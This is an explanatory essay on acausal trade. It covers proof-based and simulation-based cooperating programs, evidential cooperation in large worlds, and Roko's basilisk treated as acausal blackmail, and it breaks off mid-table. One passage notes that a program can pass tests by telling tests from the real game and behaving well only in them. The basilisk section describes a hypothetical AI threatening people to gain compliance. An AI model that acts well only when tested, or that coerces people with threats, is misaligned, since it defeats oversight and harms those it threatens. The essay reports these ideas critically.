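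Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what its partner does, however the partner's code is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the other program will help it, and helps only if it finds one. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never helps a program that refuses to help it.

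Two FairBots help each other when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is not obvious, because each helps only if it can prove that the other helps, so mutual help and mutual refusal both seem consistent with their code.

His proof uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, if a system of axioms can prove the conditional "if there is a proof of x, then x is true", it can also prove x itself. A consistent system can therefore prove the conditional only for statements that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because the conditional seems to express only trust in proofs, and one might expect it to hold for every statement. When x is a contradiction, the theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

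Now let x be "both FairBots help". If there is a proof of x, each FairBot will find a proof that the other helps, and so each will help. Anyone who reads the code can establish this conditional without running either program. Löb's theorem then guarantees that there is a proof of x, so each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and helps.

The FairBots don't have to be copies of each other. Barasz and colleagues repeat the argument for two separate implementations and show that it still works when the programs use different programming languages or, within limits, different axiom systems.

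The argument doesn't work equally well for mutual refusal, because FairBot's code has no instruction to refuse when it finds a proof of refusal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this detail matters with the example of CupodBot, which helps unless it can prove that the other program refuses. Swapping "help" and "refuse" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot, and turns the proof that two FairBots help into a proof that two CupodBots refuse, even though CupodBot looks more generous. When CupodBot meets a version of FairBot that searches proofs up to the same length, CupodBot helps and FairBot refuses. In the two-agent example, CupodBot would lose 1 unit and FairBot would gain 3.

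FairBot also helps programs that help everyone, although it would get 3 units instead of 2 by refusing them. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would refuse a partner that always refuses. PrudentBot helps FairBot and other PrudentBots but refuses programs that help everyone. The same reasoning applies in the two-agent example, where B's help gives A a reason to help only if that help depends on what A does.

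A real program could not search every possible proof, because there are infinitely many. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the solution that Critch published in 2019. Critch's version of FairBot searches only proofs up to some length k, and two copies help each other once k is large enough. How large k must be is still an open problem. Levine notes that finding an explicit figure would require establishing a technical condition for a particular proof system and then using a repaired version of the original argument. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results about such bounded programs in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Where an outcome depends on an unanswered question about proof length, they have verified only the dependence.

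Critch is clearly right that a finite proof takes less computation than a simulation that never ends. Without a figure for k, however, it is hard to say whether a proof also takes less computation than the simulations that do end.

### Payor's lemma

Agents can also reach cooperation without Löb's theorem by using a shorter result from James Payor. Let x be "everyone in the group helps", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will help, then it really will. The lemma is:

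If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

If we can prove that the group will help once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then we can prove that the group helps.

The derivation uses two rules about provability. If you have proved a statement, you may conclude that it is provable. If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. Each line below is provable.

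1. **x → (□x → x).** If the group helps, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone, because a true statement follows from any assumption.
2. **□x → □(□x → x).** If there is a proof that the group helps, there is a proof that it is trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by the two rules.
3. **□(□x → x) → x.** If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, it helps. This is the lemma's assumption.
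4. **□x → x.** If there is a proof that the group helps, it helps. This follows from lines 2 and 3, and it means that the group is trustworthy.
5. **□(□x → x).** There is a proof that the group is trustworthy, because we have just given one.
6. **x.** The group helps, by lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the conditional that Löb's theorem requires, so we could apply the theorem there. Payor's lemma reaches the conclusion in two more lines and needs weaker assumptions. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* compares the lemma's proof, which takes about six lines, with a proof of about eighteen lines that first derives Löb's theorem. It also uses the lemma to show that a group of three agents will cooperate. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* explains that the two rules are so basic that the lemma holds in all normal modal logics, a broad family of systems for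 reasoning about notions such as proof and necessity. The reference entry *Payor's Lemma* expresses hope for a version that covers agents who reason with probabilities, a setting where Löb's theorem fails.

The shorter proof applies to agents with a different rule from FairBot's. FairBot helps when it can prove that its partner will help. Payor's agents help when they can prove that a proof that everyone will help would be enough to make everyone help. A reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* pointed out that this rule would also make an agent help if it proved that there was no proof that everyone will help, and asked why anyone would adopt it. The answer was that this never happens, because a consistent system cannot prove that a statement has no proof of any length.

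Payor explained his original idea as a way to break the loop. An agent considers what its opponent is thinking, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. He later thought this assumption was too strong when two agents apply it to each other, because it leads to some unnecessary refusals. He also dislikes Löbian proofs as a model of good reasoning, and would prefer agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it.

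### Trading without a detailed model

FairBot and Payor's agents need an exact description of their partners. An agent that relies on correlated reasoning can work with much less information, because it treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Evidential cooperation in large worlds depends on this inference.

A simple model shows how little A needs to know. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *s* that B reasons as A does and will therefore make the same choice. Otherwise, B helps with probability *b*, whatever A chooses. Then

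- q = *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*
- r = (1 − *s*)*b*

so q − r = *s*. In the two-agent example, A should help if *s* is greater than a third. A doesn't need to know *b*, because the agents whose choices are unrelated to A's are as likely to help in one case as in the other. Nor does A need to run a model of B, because A's own deliberation provides the evidence.

The hard part is estimating *s*. Oesterheld told Filan that it is hard to judge how similar two people are in the relevant way, even if they are brothers who grew up together. The problem is easier for software, since two copies of the same program can play against each other.

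An agent can also help partners without knowing whether they exist. It considers what kinds of agents there might be, how likely each kind is and what each would value. Let π be the probability that a suitable partner exists, and let *g* be the gap between q and r if it does. Helping is worthwhile for A when 3π*g* > 1. Even if the partner's choice is certain to match A's, π must be greater than a third.

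A favour can be worthwhile if several kinds of agents value it, even if each kind is unlikely to exist. Suppose there are three possible kinds of partner, each with a 20% chance of existing, a gap of 0.8, and the ability to give A 3 units. If A trades with only one kind, it gives up 1 unit for an expected return of 0.48. If the same act benefits all three, the expected return rises to 1.44. Critch likewise advises aiming at what many possible partners would value.

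An agent has to base these probabilities on something, such as general ideas about which goals and abilities are common among intelligent beings. Proponents admit that when goals are complicated, an agent may be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing. Using a probability distribution avoids the computation that simulation requires, but the distribution can be badly wrong.

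Duclaux and colleagues combine this approach with proof. One of their programs receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. For each candidate, it searches for a proof that the candidate would help it. It then helps if the candidates with proofs have a high enough total probability. If that total is 60%, the program helps with a threshold of 50% and refuses with a threshold of 80%. Unlike FairBot, it can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be a candidate for which it found no proof.

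### A simulation that does end

Acausal trade doesn't require simulation, but simulation can work. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, which helps unconditionally with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move.

When two of these programs meet with ε = 0.1, each run has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain. A chain therefore lasts 10 runs on average, counting the first, and only about one in 200 goes beyond 50 runs. The last program in the chain helps, and each earlier one copies the answer of the one after it, so both programs always help.

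Against a partner that always refuses, the program helps 10% of the time and loses 0.1 units on average. The refuser gains 0.3 but would have gained 2 by helping, so it has no reason to refuse. In terms of the two-agent example, q is 1 and r is 0.1. A smaller ε reduces the loss to refusers but makes the simulation longer. With ε = 0.01, the average chain has 100 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the program's drawbacks.

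Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random ending also solves the problem with a fixed depth. The simulated partner faces the same program as the real partner does, so it cannot recognise a shallower version and use that to help in the simulation but refuse in the real game.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer develop this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) because they consider it more practical than proof. They point out that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it. The two methods are compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot will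 cooperate, so trading partners need not agree on a method in advance.

If three players used Oesterheld's program, each program would have to simulate the other two. Cooper and colleagues explain that more than one simulation per program brings back the infinite recursion. With ε = 0.1, each run would start an average of 1.8 new runs. If the random choices were independent, the process would have only a one-in-nine chance of stopping.

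### Does simulation give access to more partners?

One objection to Critch is that agents who give up simulation will have fewer partners. They could trade only with agents whose decisions already correlate with theirs, or with agents they can prove will help if they do. On this view, nested simulation is meant to link agents that had no link before, by letting each see what the other does and respond to it.

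Simulation has an advantage over formal proof. Oesterheld's program can cooperate with a neural network that reasons nothing like it does, even if nobody can prove how the network will behave. But simulating B cannot make B cooperative, so if B refuses whatever A does, there will be no trade. B can also make its help depend on A's without using simulation.

The objection also leaves out ways of predicting an agent that require neither exact simulation nor proof. In the two-agent example, B only has to predict A correctly more than two-thirds of the time. If B is a good judge of character and is right 70% of the time, A's expected gain from helping is 0.2. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to assign probabilities to what the program will do before finding a proof.

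Simulating B exactly also requires B's program and the inputs B will receive, and in principle A could use the same information to look for a proof. The person who raised the objection granted that one can hardly simulate agents about whom one can prove nothing. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and provability as "two sides of the same coin", because a simulation that finishes is itself a proof of what the program does. So simulation can widen A's choice of partners when A has B's code but cannot analyse it, though not when A doesn't know the code.

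### How realistic is readable source code?

FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot start with an exact copy of the other program, which isolated agents have no way to exchange. The exchange also creates a causal link, because A's choice of program affects what B does if B's program reads A's code. A CDT agent facing FairBot would therefore submit FairBot too, because it would get 2 units, while a program that always refused would get 0. Barasz and colleagues see their results as support for some of the intuitions behind superrationality. The results show that two agents can condition on each other without an endless loop, but they don't settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals or explain how A could learn B's code from a distance.

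Oesterheld told Filan that shared source code models some interactions between AI systems quite literally, because the people who deploy them could choose to publish the code. He added that humans have no close equivalent, since one person has at most a vague model of how another's brain works.

A program with access to another program's code can't necessarily work out what that code will do, either. Filan took part in a tournament in which contestants submitted short programs to play an open-source prisoner's dilemma. Many of the programs simply searched for text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from about 2014, in which he thought the winner had included the text other programs searched for and then defected anyway.

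Until recently, most work on these games was theoretical and concerned handwritten programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had large language models write the programs, and found that the models produced code that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. This is evidence that a game theorist doesn't have to design such strategies, but the programs still received each other's full code.

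Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption" and study what happens without it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation could survive in equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only its own program. It also increased how much cooperation emerged when more successful programs became more common over time.

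They also prove that partial information can be worthless. If A and B could each always replace their program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes with fixed choices of program are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both refuse to cooperate. Testing A's program in advance doesn't help if A can tell the tests from the real game and behave well only in the tests.

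If isolated agents rely on predicting each other, each prediction has to vary with the agent being predicted, as in Newcomb's problem. Agents whose reasoning is correlated don't need such predictions, because A's decision can be evidence about B's even if B knows nothing about A in particular.

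## Does acausal trade presuppose a multiverse?

Acausal trade requires only some probability that a suitable partner exists whom one cannot affect. That partner could be in the next room, so the concept does not presuppose a multiverse. However, the best-known argument that humans should trade acausally, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), requires a very large world, and most of the claimed practical importance of acausal trade comes from that argument.

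### Where the impression comes from

Writers often put the second agent in another universe so that they don't have to explain why the two agents can't make contact. ECL's former name adds to the impression that acausal trade requires a multiverse. Treutlein gives the name as "multiverse-wide cooperation via superrationality", while *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which is behind some of this research, uses the shorter "multiverse-wide superrationality".

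"Multiverse" has an unusually broad meaning in these names. Oesterheld uses it for any physical theory on which the universe is large enough to contain many agents, including theories with a single, ordinary, infinite space. He notes that the cosmologist Max Tegmark uses the word this way but few others do. Treutlein likewise calls far-apart regions of one space separate "universes" if nothing in one can affect the other.

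A 2014 Slate article about Roko's basilisk, *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*, also linked timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, to parallel universes and quantum mechanics. But in *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky presents the theory as an extension of causal diagrams that represents uncertainty about correlated computations. Such computations can occur within a single universe, as when two pocket calculators on different continents carry out the same calculation.

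Some writing related to acausal trade does discuss quantum mechanics. In his post, Roko proposed buying a lottery ticket because, as *Roko's basilisk* explains, the buyer would win "in some quantum branch". This was a way to raise money and had no bearing on how two agents might trade. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) discusses both Newcomb's problem and the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he uses to argue that physics is compatible with a deterministic world. Oesterheld points out that Drescher does not connect Everett's interpretation with cooperation between similar reasoners.

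### Partners in one ordinary universe

Suppose an experimenter puts you and an exact copy of you in separate sealed rooms and gives each of you the choice from the two-agent example. Each of you cares only about your own payoff. As with the earlier copies, EDT and FDT recommend helping and CDT recommends refusing, whether or not there is a multiverse.

The partner could also live on a planet in our own universe, with the same physical laws, that is so distant that no signal you send today will ever reach it if space is expanding. You don't know whether anybody lives there, so π, the probability that a suitable partner exists, falls below 1. If the gap between q and r would be 0.9 for such a partner, helping is worthwhile when π is above about 0.37. You can believe π is that high without believing in any other universe.

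You may meet a copy of yourself in the next room after you have both chosen, but you will never have any contact with a copy in another universe. Trade is called "fully" acausal when the agents are permanently isolated, rather than having futures that later overlap.

The difference matters most for a CDT agent. In the two-agent example, refusing is better for such an agent by 1 unit. But if it expects a copy angered by a refusal to make its life worse by more than 1 unit once the doors open, it will help, because its choice causes the later treatment. So cooperation between neighbours does not show that either reasoned acausally, unless the experimenter makes sure that they never find out about each other. Examples that put the copy in another universe are useful because they remove this complication. But the correlation between the choices is the same in both places, so an EDT agent that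 expects no later contact has the same reason to help a neighbouring copy as to help one in another universe.

### Large universes, quantum branches and merely possible agents

Discussions of acausal trade often run together several kinds of distant agent, and different arguments depend on different ones.

ECL needs only a single, very large universe. Space may be infinite, and Oesterheld quotes Tegmark, who in 2003 described this as the simplest and most popular cosmological model. A finite universe could also be enough if it expands and collapses in endless cycles, with civilisations in many of them. In either case, all the civilisations could live under the physical laws we know.

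According to Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists support this view. ECL can count people in other branches as further partners, but the branches have a more distinctive role in an argument addressed to CDT agents. As we saw, a CDT agent will commit itself to cooperating with copies that do not exist yet. If Everett is right, near-copies of you come into existence all the time, and a commitment you make today causes them to cooperate tomorrow and in thirty years.

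Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of his argument applies even to causal decision theorists. This version does not extend to extraterrestrials. People in branches that have only just split also have little to trade because their values are nearly the same, but people in branches that split thirty years earlier may want quite different things.

Some cosmologists go further and propose, under a popular theory called eternal inflation, that there are many universes with different numbers of dimensions, particles and physical constants. Their inhabitants could take part in ECL too, but the argument for ECL works without them. They would probably be harder to trade with, since guessing what agents want is already difficult when they live under familiar laws.

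An agent may be "merely possible" only in the sense that you do not know whether it exists, in which case π accounts for that uncertainty. Updateless reasoning can also give weight to situations that you know did not happen. In a case Oesterheld describes, called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

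Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. An EDT agent that has seen the coin keeps its $100. The person who would have collected the $10,000 does not have to exist in this universe or any other. An updateless agent could in principle apply the same reasoning to a trading partner it knows does not exist, but ECL does not require this.

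Modal realism, the view that every possible world exists just as ours does, would seem to remove the reason for acausal trade, even though it makes every conceivable partner real. Oesterheld notes that if the view were true, everything that can happen would happen in some world, whatever anyone did. No action would then seem better than any other, so an agent would have no reason to help a partner rather than refuse.

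### What a large world adds

Oesterheld's 2017 argument for ECL combines a claim about the size of the world with the reasoning about correlated choices. It runs as follows.

1. The universe probably contains a vast number of agents whom we cannot affect.
2. Some of them think about such choices in much the same way as we do, so our decision is evidence about theirs.
3. Many of these agents have different goals from ours, and they care about what happens in our part of the universe, as we care about what happens in theirs.
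4. Agents sometimes have the opportunity to do a great deal for other values at little cost to their own.
5. If we take such opportunities, we should expect more of the others to take theirs, and the benefit to our values can outweigh what we gave up.

The art lover in the first section illustrated steps 3 and 4. Real agents are rarely close copies, so the link in step 2 will usually be weak. Step 1 matters because many weak links can have a large combined effect. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us in this decision. If that still leaves a billion agents, each of whom is 1% more likely to cooperate if we do, our cooperation is evidence of 10 million additional cooperators.

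To see whether helping is worthwhile, we also need to know what each cooperator contributes. Suppose a million agents are each 0.1 percentage points more likely to help if you do, and each one's help is worth 0.01 units to you. Your helping is then evidence of 1,000 additional helpers, and the expected gain is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10.

If helping costs you 1 unit, you come out 9 ahead.

The result is fragile because the gain is a product of three numbers that nobody can measure. If each agent is only 0.005 percentage points more likely to help, rather than 0.1, you should expect 50 additional helpers. Their help is worth a total of 0.5 units to you, so helping leaves you 0.5 units worse off. It's hard to see how anyone could tell by reflection which of the two percentages is right. A twentyfold reduction in the number of agents, or in the value of their help, would have the same effect.

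Now suppose the world is small and contains only 1,000 suitable partners. With the other figures unchanged, the expected gain is 0.01 units, a hundredth of what you give up by helping. Helping would be worthwhile only if each partner were more than 10 percentage points more likely to help when you help than when you don't.

Oesterheld thinks that acausal reasoning rarely matters between people on Earth, even though there are billions of us. He regards that population as comparatively small, and we usually have other evidence about how people will behave, so our own choice adds less evidence. We also tend to deal with the same people repeatedly, so strategies such as tit for tat can sustain cooperation causally. Large elections may be an exception. Decision theorists cite them as a realistic case where EDT and CDT can imply different choices, because one person's decision to vote is evidence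 about whether many like-minded people will vote.

Denying that there is a multiverse therefore does not refute acausal trade. The copies in the sealed rooms still face the same choice, and the dispute between CDT and its rivals is still open. But if the world is also small, most of the claimed practical stakes disappear.

Uncertainty about the size of the world is less damaging. If you think there is a 50% chance that the million agents exist, the expected gain is still 5, and helping remains worthwhile as long as the probability is above 10%. Oesterheld suggests that we should act as though the world is large, since our decisions matter much more if it is. He adds that this depends on the agent's values. An agent who wants to raise average welfare across the whole world has more influence if the world is small, and might sensibly act as though it were.

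### When greater size does not help

The calculation with a million agents leaves out what you lose when agents who share your values also help others. Suppose there are 9,000 such agents besides the million, and each is also 0.1 percentage points more likely to help if you do. If you help, you should expect 9 more of them to give up 1 unit each. Together with your own unit, that is a loss of 10 units, which cancels the entire gain even though these agents make up less than 1% of the total.

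In a large population, the result depends on the proportions of agents with different values, as it does in Treutlein's model of ECL as a bargaining problem. Here, the trade can benefit you only if agents with other values outnumber those who share yours by more than a hundred to one. A larger world makes your own sacrifice negligible by comparison, but you still can't benefit if that ratio is too low.

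Size also makes no difference if each helper benefits only a fixed number of recipients. Oesterheld considers *n* agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can either produce *u* units for its own values or give *v* units to each of *k* agents chosen at random from the group. If everyone helps, there are *n* helpers, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of picking you. You can therefore expect

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *v* = *kv*,

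and helping is better for you when *kv* is greater than *u*. The size of the group has dropped out, because a larger group contains more helpers but each is less likely to choose you. With *k* = 1 and *v* = 3, you can expect 3 units whether there are a hundred agents or a billion.

The earlier calculation avoided this by assuming that each helper was worth 0.01 units to you however many other agents there were. That assumption is plausible if a single act benefits everyone with certain values. Relieving suffering, for instance, benefits every agent who wants less suffering anywhere, and the benefit to one doesn't reduce the benefit to another.

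Oesterheld argues that multiplying a small probability by a large number of agents differs from Pascal's mugging, although the two may look alike. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for your wallet but will almost certainly not deliver it. By contrast, if a box holds a million balls and each has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that it contains plenty of blue balls. Similarly, if a million agents decide largely independently, some additional help is almost certain.

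This reply depends on where the 0.1 percentage points come from. Each agent might have a slight tendency to choose as you do, as in the example with the balls. Or you might think there is a one in a thousand chance that all million choices match yours, and that otherwise none is connected to yours. The expected gain is 10 either way, but in the second case you will almost certainly get nothing in return for your unit. Oesterheld allows for this by limiting his reply to people who are not sceptical of the underlying assumptions.

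### If the world is infinite

An infinite universe is the simplest way to get a large world, but the calculations above all assume a finite number of agents. Suppose the world already contains infinite value. In ordinary arithmetic with infinity, ∞ + 10 = ∞, so gaining 10 units doesn't change the total, and neither does losing 1. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends an alternative to maximising expected value, calls this the worst case for ethical reasoning based on consequences, because no finite difference we can make would matter.

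The difficulty remains even if choices are correlated. If infinitely many agents reason as you do, your choice is linked to an infinite amount of value, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "class action". But adding infinite value to an infinite total leaves the total infinite, and if the world contains infinite good and infinite bad, the total is undefined. Oesterheld is unsure whether class action makes the problem harder or is a step towards a solution. He expects the eventual solution to preserve most of the conclusions that hold for finite worlds.

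One possible solution is to compare proportions instead of totals, as Treutlein's condition already does. But proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order in which you count. Half of the whole numbers are even if you list them in the usual order, but only a third are even if you list the same numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. For agents in a single infinite space, we could count outward from Earth in larger and larger spheres, but separate universes have no such natural order.

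*Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses a number system in which finite and infinite quantities obey the same arithmetic. If ω is an infinite number in this system, ω + 10 is greater than ω, so a gain of 10 units counts even in a world of infinite value. But we would still need a way to decide which number represents the value of a world with infinitely many inhabitants.

*Exceeding Expectations* instead proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that, whatever you do, there is a 45% chance that the world has infinite positive value, a 45% chance that it has infinite negative value and a 10% chance that its value is finite. In the finite case, helping leaves you 9 units better off than refusing. The expected value of each option is undefined, because positive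 and negative infinity can't be added. But helping dominates refusing, so under this rule you should help. If helping might instead leave you 1 unit worse off in the finite case, because no other agent's choice is connected with yours, neither option dominates in this simple comparison.

The difficulty also disappears if there is a limit to how much the agent can value any outcome. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a proposal for how to choose when you don't know which of several observers you are, works with infinitely many observers as long as their utilities have such a limit or there are only finitely many options. But a limit could undermine the case for ECL. The sum of 10 assumed that each additional helper adds another 0.01 units, however much value there already is. If any number of additional helpers can add at most 0.5 units in total, it isn't worth giving up 1 unit for them.

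## Is acausal trade the same as acausal blackmail?

No, although the same reasoning could support either. In acausal blackmail, an agent tries to gain compliance through a threat that the victim has to infer because the two cannot interact. The distant agents in our examples so far could offer benefits, but an agent that can predict A's choice might instead be able to threaten harm. Most people first encounter acausal reasoning through a story about such a threat, Roko's basilisk.

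### What Roko argued

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a benevolent, superintelligent AI built to follow Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning it would pursue what humanity would want on reflection. According to the Alignment Forum's reconstruction of the argument, such an AI would want to exist as early as possible. It might therefore commit itself to punishing everyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko thought the AI would mainly target people who had considered this argument, since they could best model its reasoning. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put you in danger.

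The entry illustrates the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows his source code. He will do things she likes if she has left him a lot of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice is sure that Bob will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money.

Only Bob's side of this is acausal. Alice acts first, so her choice can causally affect what Bob does later, and even a CDT agent in her position would pay if it were sure of the punishment. But by the time Bob can punish Alice, she has already either paid or not. If Bob followed CDT, he wouldn't punish her, and Alice could see this in his code. For the threat to work, Bob needs something like timeless decision theory, which lets him treat Alice's accurate model of him as another place where his own decision procedure runs.

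Roko's conclusion was that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

### How the story got away from its author

Other LessWrong users rejected the argument at once. Yudkowsky replied with a furious comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic for about five years. That comment made the basilisk famous, but it also distinguished trade from blackmail, recommending a policy to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail".

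The ban kept this distinction from becoming widely known. An anonymous RationalWiki editor inferred from the deletion that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and RationalWiki was the main source on the affair for several years. A 2014 Slate article called the AI's scheme "this sort of trade" in one sentence and "this sort of blackmail" in the next. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea.

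In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger (2015) pointed out that anyone with a little standing on the forum could post there, so the post's appearance was no sign that others agreed with it. He also announced that the ban was no longer in effect. His most important correction was that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, whereas many accounts present the argument as a reason to donate to AI research or help build the AI. When another user objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the researchers' gates, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

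Bensinger traces the mistake to a confusion about conditionals. "If we build this AI, it will torture people who didn't help" can be a reason to help for someone who takes the AI's arrival as given, but it can equally be a reason not to build the AI for someone who thinks that is still possible. He adds that the sites that describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anybody who used it as one.

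Roko's own words make clear what he meant, but it is harder to establish how many people he persuaded, because the ban also silenced those who might have said. The Alignment Forum entry notes this difficulty, though it quotes a long-standing user, Gwern, who knew of only a few people who took the basilisk very seriously. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which secular communities return to religious themes. The abstract of her paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), reports "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Both descriptions can be true, since a few frightened people and an angry moderator can cause an uproar among people who don't believe the argument.

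Journalists still tell the story of Roko's basilisk backwards. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), the wise course for anyone who has heard of the basilisk is to "work in good faith to bring this A.I. into existence". The essay then attacks people in the AI industry for treating their technology as inevitable and insists that humanity could collectively refuse to permit it, which is close to the conclusion Roko drew.

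An article in the Croatian tabloid 24sata tells readers that they became targets by reading it, and calls the threat logically inevitable. It later reports that most experts reject the idea and gives two of their objections. It also explains that, according to timeless decision theory, agents can make deals across time and space by predicting one another, but its only example of such a deal is the threat. A reader who learned about acausal trade from this article would have no reason to think that anyone could gain from it.

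### Offers, threats and the baseline

The no-interaction baseline, which is 0 for each agent in the two-agent example, distinguishes acausal trade from acausal blackmail. Suppose B demands something that lowers A's payoff by 2 units and raises B's by 2, and will otherwise inflict a punishment that lowers A's payoff by 10 units and B's by 1.

| | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither considers the other** | 0 | 0 |
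| **A and B help each other** | +2 | +2 |
| **A pays what B demands** | −2 | +2 |
| **A refuses and B punishes** | −10 | −1 |

A trade leaves both parties above the baseline. If A turns down an honest offer, A returns to the baseline of 0 and has at worst wasted some time. Under a threat, A can only choose between two losses. A would have been better off if B had never thought of A, whereas a trading partner is worth finding. Trade also creates value, 4 units in this case. Giving in to the threat only moves 2 units from A to B, and carrying it out destroys 11.

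A single policy can include both trade and blackmail. Suppose Bob rewards Alice if she pays him and harms her if she doesn't, but would have left her alone if he had never considered her. The reward is then an offer and the harm is a threat. If the reward is worth more to Alice than the money, Bob doesn't need the threat, and an Alice who knew this would trade with a Bob who only offered the reward.

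The baseline is less clear when the threatened harm is the loss of help. Suppose B can run hospitals, which A values at 3 units because A wants less suffering anywhere. B adopts a policy of running them only if it predicts that A will do it a favour that leaves A 1 unit worse off. A then gets 2 if it does the favour and 0 if it doesn't. If B would have run the hospitals anyway, A's baseline is 3 and both outcomes are below it, so B is making a threat. If B would otherwise never have opened any hospitals, the baseline is 0 and the same policy is an offer.

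A can't tell from the two outcomes alone whether B is making an offer or a threat. That depends on what B would have done without considering A, which A has to guess because it can't observe B. One clue is what B loses when A refuses. Closing the hospitals sets back B's own goals if B had its own reasons to run them, but B loses nothing by leaving them unopened if it had no such reasons. This clue is weak if B barely cares either way. B might also have let its hospitals close in the past so that it could demand something for reopening them, in which case the apparent offer is part of a threat.

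The basilisk is a clear case of blackmail. The AI's only reason to torture people for failing to donate is to back up its threat, so without the threat it would leave them alone.

### How the same inference could carry a threat

Take B's conditional policy from the prediction route and replace the help with a punishment, so that B punishes A if and only if it expects A to refuse, and let *a* again be the probability that B's prediction is right. For an EDT agent, the options are worth:

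- paying: −2 − 10(1 − *a*)
- refusing: −10*a*

Paying is better when the accuracy *a* is above 0.6. At 90% accuracy, A expects to lose 3 units by paying and 9 by refusing. An isolated CDT agent would refuse at any accuracy, so it is safe from this threat for the same reason that it can't trade.

This calculation takes B's policy as given. People who think acausal blackmail fails usually doubt that B would adopt such a policy, or that A could know if it had.

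### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

The most common objection is that punishment would be pointless. Once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did years ago uses resources and cannot make the AI exist any sooner. 24sata calls this the strongest counterargument.

This objection is decisive against a threatener who follows CDT. But Yudkowsky warned against relying on it alone, because most arguments against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also count against it. The second expedition in our earlier example gives up 1 unit for a partner who helped or refused a century before. If that can be rational, punishing a century-old refusal at a loss to oneself can't be irrational merely because it comes too late. A defender of acausal trade therefore needs a different objection.

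The threatener doesn't have to lose much by punishing, either. In the example, A loses only 2 units by giving in. If the threatener punished three in ten refusers at random, A would still expect to lose 3 units by refusing. People who take the basilisk seriously have suggested that an AI could limit its losses this way, by carrying out its threat in only a small share of the worlds where it exists.

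### Refusing as a policy

Yudkowsky favors a policy of refusing all blackmail. A threatener that can predict its victims' responses gains nothing by threatening someone who will never give in. Whether refusal works then depends on how many threateners base their threats on such predictions.

Let *f* be the chance that A faces a threatener who threatens regardless of whether A would give in and punishes every refusal, and let *g* be the chance that A faces one who threatens only if it correctly predicts that A would give in.

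| | Threatens regardless (*f*) | Threatens only predicted payers (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's policy is to pay** | −2 | −2 |
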